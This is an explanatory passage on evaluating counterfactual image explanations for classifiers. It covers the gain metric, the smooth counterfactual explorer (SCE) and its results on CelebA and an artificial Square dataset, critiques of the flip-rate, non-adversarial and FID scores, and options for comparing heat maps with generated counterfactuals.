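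Finally, *gain* measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair a biased network. The repair method is counterfactual knowledge distillation, with a program that has access to the truth as the teacher. With A for accuracy on test data without the bias,

gain = (A(after) − A(before)) / (1 − A(before)).

An improvement from 60 to 90 per cent removes three quarters of the errors, so the gain is 75 per cent.

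### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender and colleagues then built a program to meet these aims, the smooth counterfactual explorer, or SCE.

1. **Smoothing.** SCE trains a copy of the classifier to match the original on altered and blended pictures as well as ordinary ones. The copy also has smoother activation functions. Its score should keep the general trends of the original and lose the small irregularities.
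2. **Search.** At each step, SCE follows the copy's gradient, calculated through a diffusion model to suppress changes that don't look natural.
3. **Restoring.** After each step, it puts back the original content wherever little has changed. ACE did this only once, at the end.
4. **Stopping.** The search ends when the original classifier changes its decision.
5. **Locking.** For the next counterfactual, SCE blocks the changes it has already used. If the first picture removed a bow tie, the second has to find something else, such as a hat.

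The table shows results, in percentages, for two networks. One recognises blond hair in CelebA. The other works on Square, an artificial dataset in which the network should judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness nearly always matches the square's and is easier to learn.

| Data | Method | Flip rate | Flips that carry over to the copy (NA) | Diversity | Sparsity | Gain |
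|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Blond | ACE | 51.0 | 80.4 | 46.6 | 75.8 | – |
| | DiME | 92.0 | 64.1 | 51.9 | 72.3 | – |
| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 52.3 | 39.2 | 72.2 | – |
| | SCE | 91.0 | 97.8 | 75.5 | 79.3 | – |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.4 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 1.6 | 87.9 | −3.3 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 93.4 |

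DiME and SCE have similar flip rates on blond hair. DiME succeeds on 59 per cent of the photographs and SCE on 89 per cent when flips must also carry over to the copy.

ACE's results on Square show why the columns should be read together. ACE has the best non-adversarial rate and the best sparsity, but it changed the decision in only 3.4 per cent of attempts, and both scores exclude the failed attempts. Bender and colleagues corrected this in their October 2026 study of DiDAE by counting transferable flips as a share of all photographs. In that study's runs on Square, ACE scored 1.2 per cent.

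On Square, the background covers most of the picture, so a method that keeps pixel changes small tends to avoid changing it. DiME's dominant rate was 0 and ACE's was 37 per cent. SCE's was 104 per cent, so its counterfactuals changed the background slightly more often than the network relied on it. The later study's score also penalises rates above 100 per cent, by replacing the ratio r with exp(−|ln r|), which gives 0.5 for both r = 0.5 and r = 2.

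SCE did worse than ACE on smiles, flipping 81 per cent of decisions to ACE's 99 per cent. Of those flips, 93 per cent carried over for SCE and 98 per cent for ACE. Smiles are small and local, which suits the older methods.

Removing one part of SCE at a time on Square shows what each contributes. Without the smooth copy, the flip rate fell from 100 to 2 per cent. Without the diffusion model, only 41 per cent of flips carried over, and the gain fell to 33 per cent. Without locking, diversity fell from 95.5 to 7.4 but the gain fell only from 93.4 to 89.9, so varied explanations hardly mattered for repairing the network on this dataset.

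### Testing the tests

The same researchers devised these scores and SCE, and the scores closely match what SCE is designed to do. SCE has a mechanism that forces counterfactuals apart, so a high diversity score is almost guaranteed. The non-adversarial rate also favours SCE, because SCE follows the gradient of one copy of the classifier and another copy is used to check whether the flips count. For a later version of the method, Zeid and Bender state that they trained the judging classifier in much the same way as the one that guides their search. ACE and DiME follow the original classifier's gradient and don't have this advantage.

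A copy also may not share the original's faults. Suppose the original is the freight-car classifier f = b + 3g − 2, where b is the car body and g the graffiti, and that both are equally visible in every training picture. Then b = g, so f gives the same scores on those pictures as h = 3b + g − 2, which relies mainly on the car body. A copy that learns only from f's outputs on them could therefore become h. If the graffiti on a car with b = g = 1 is faded to g = 0.3, the original's score falls to −0.1 and its decision changes, but the copy's score is still 1.3. The non-adversarial rate would count this counterfactual as adversarial, although it correctly shows that the original depends on graffiti. Training the copy on altered pictures makes such a mismatch less likely, but can't rule it out.

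The opposite error is possible too, because two networks trained on the same data can respond to the same meaningless pattern. Bender and colleagues' 2026 study warns that a pattern that fools both the classifier and its copy passes the fidelity test, and that if it also fools the encoder, it can score well on sparsity and diversity too. The study's example is SCE. On blond hair, 96.5 per cent of SCE's flips carried over, but randomly chosen examples often show masks and textures painted over the face. The 2025 paper had interpreted somewhat similar pictures more generously. When SCE made a smiling face "serious" either with heavy make-up or by outlining the face in black without changing the smile, the paper presented these as two influential features. They may be, but a high non-adversarial rate doesn't establish that.

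#### Gain

The 2026 study trusts gain most, because it ends with the network's accuracy on real photographs that no generator has touched. It argues that meaningless edits can't earn a gain because they teach the network nothing. Gain is a better test than the others for this reason, but it often disagrees with them:

- On Square, the 2026 study gives DiME a gain of 69 per cent, although it produced transferable flips for only 8 per cent of the pictures. In the 2025 paper, with a somewhat different set-up, DiME's gain was 9 per cent.
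- On blond hair with gender as the spurious feature, Zeid and Bender report a gain of 21.7 per cent for DiME and 21.6 per cent for their own method. Only 19 per cent of DiME's flips carried over, compared with all of theirs.
- In the same test, SCE's gain was 15.0 per cent, well behind DiME's. The 2026 study has them the other way round, with 23.4 per cent for SCE and 16.0 per cent for DiME.

Bender and colleagues suggest that a few reasonable pictures may be enough to repair a network on a simple dataset, which would explain DiME's success on Square. If so, gain would be a poor guide to the typical picture a user sees. The score is also noisy. Over four runs on Square, ACE's gain averaged 38.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 38.8. It is noisier still for accurate networks, because the formula divides by the remaining errors. DiDAE's correction of the freight-car classifier raised average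 group accuracy by less than one percentage point, but this counts as a gain of 21.6 per cent.

A more basic limitation is that gain assumes a teacher who knows the truth and never gets tired or confused. The DiDAE study replaced this teacher with the researchers, who made one decision per group of before-and-after pictures. On Square this worked just as well, with a gain of 80 per cent. On blond hair the gain fell from 33 to 21 per cent, because one decision per group is too crude when an edit changes several things. The researchers also knew the bias already, and someone who didn't might do worse.

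Gain also can't score an explanation of a network that has no fault to repair. The 2025 paper doesn't report gain for its ordinary smile and hair classifiers.

### Why a better-looking picture can be a worse explanation

Suppose a network classifies a graffitied railway car as a freight car because of the graffiti, and two programs try to change the label to "passenger car". One redraws the vehicle as a clean passenger coach with windows. The other only smears grey over the graffiti. The coach would score better on FID and probably in any survey about realism, but it changes so much that nobody can tell what the network responded to. The smeared picture shows that it was the graffiti. Bender and colleagues (2025) also conclude that a poor image that clearly and correctly reveals the cue is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. An explanation should show how the classifier works,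 whereas image editing aims at a good picture.

With the smeared picture, the network might be responding to the grey smear instead of the missing graffiti. Smearing a clean panel of the same size would help to check this.

Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues give a real example in *V-CECE*, using street scenes that a network labels "stop" or "move". On this task, ACE changes 99.9 per cent of decisions with an FID of 1.02, which is close to perfect. They object that such edits are often so subtle that users may struggle to see why the decision changed. Their own method chooses whole objects to add, remove or replace, and Stable Diffusion makes one edit at a time until the label changes. For a DenseNet, an ordinary convolutional network, this succeeded in 85 to 89 per cent of cases, with an FID between 82 and 99.

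In one scene, a car blocked the road. The first edit removed it, and people agreed that the answer should now be "move". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model used as a classifier, changed its answer at that point. The DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, when the pavement and a building had also disappeared and a halo had formed. The final picture is ugly, but the sequence shows that removing the car wasn't enough for this network, which a user could not learn from ACE's nearly invisible edits. It is less clear what finally changed the decision, and it could have been the damage to the picture. In a small survey, people found only about 60 per cent of the pictures made for the DenseNet visually correct.

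Spanos and colleagues interpret the poor scores as evidence that the DenseNet doesn't use objects the way people do. They may be right, but then a high FID can reflect a weak generator, a weak method or an unusual classifier.

For reasons like these, the 2026 DiDAE study reports neither FID nor any distance. It argues that FID evaluates a set of pictures rather than a single explanation, and that a distance gives better scores to many small changes than to one clear one. The study shows 16 randomly drawn photographs with every attempt by every method, including the failures. The sample is small, but readers can see the masks on SCE's faces at a glance.

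### Scoring a heat map and a picture on one scale

None of these scores can compare a counterfactual image with a saliency map. A saliency map has no flip rate because it doesn't propose a new input, and its FID would be meaningless because it would compare the map's colours with those of photographs. Researchers test saliency maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, but a generated image doesn't rank pixels. Checking whether a picture passes through a network's layers as photographs do also works only for methods that produce pictures.

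Scoring explanations by success at a shared task avoids this problem, because the program measures what somebody achieves with an explanation, whatever its form. The task could be repairing a biased network, where the DiDAE study already uses gain to compare unrelated methods. On Square, a method that gives more weight to rare groups of training pictures reached 21 per cent, one that makes the network less sensitive to a labelled artefact reached 56, and counterfactual images reached 80. The comparison could include heat maps if a teacher marked the highlighted regions that shouldn't matter and a program trained the network to ignore them.

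However, the result would depend on that training rule as well as on the maps. It would also depend on the bias, because a map can direct the teacher to a copyright tag but not to a colour tint. A fair comparison would need several rules for each kind of explanation and several kinds of bias, so it would produce a table of results instead of one number.

Zeid and Bender used another shared task, finding a counterfactual. They let different signals guide the same search on blond hair and counted the attempts that changed the judging classifier's decision. The ordinary gradient succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts, integrated gradients in 36, SmoothGrad in 56 and the gradient of their smooth copy in 72. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both make heat maps, and this test ranks them by how well they guide a program rather than by appearance, although they weren't designed for that use.

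A third possibility is to replace the user with a vision-language model, which would be given a heat map or a counterfactual image and asked to predict the network's decision on a new photograph. This would be much cheaper than a study with people, but somebody would first have to check that the explanations that help the model also help people. There is reason to doubt that they do. According to Bender and colleagues, the heat-map study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also found that automatic scores barely predicted which maps helped people. A model might also detect changes too faint for people to see, in which case an adversarial change would again count as a helpful explanation.
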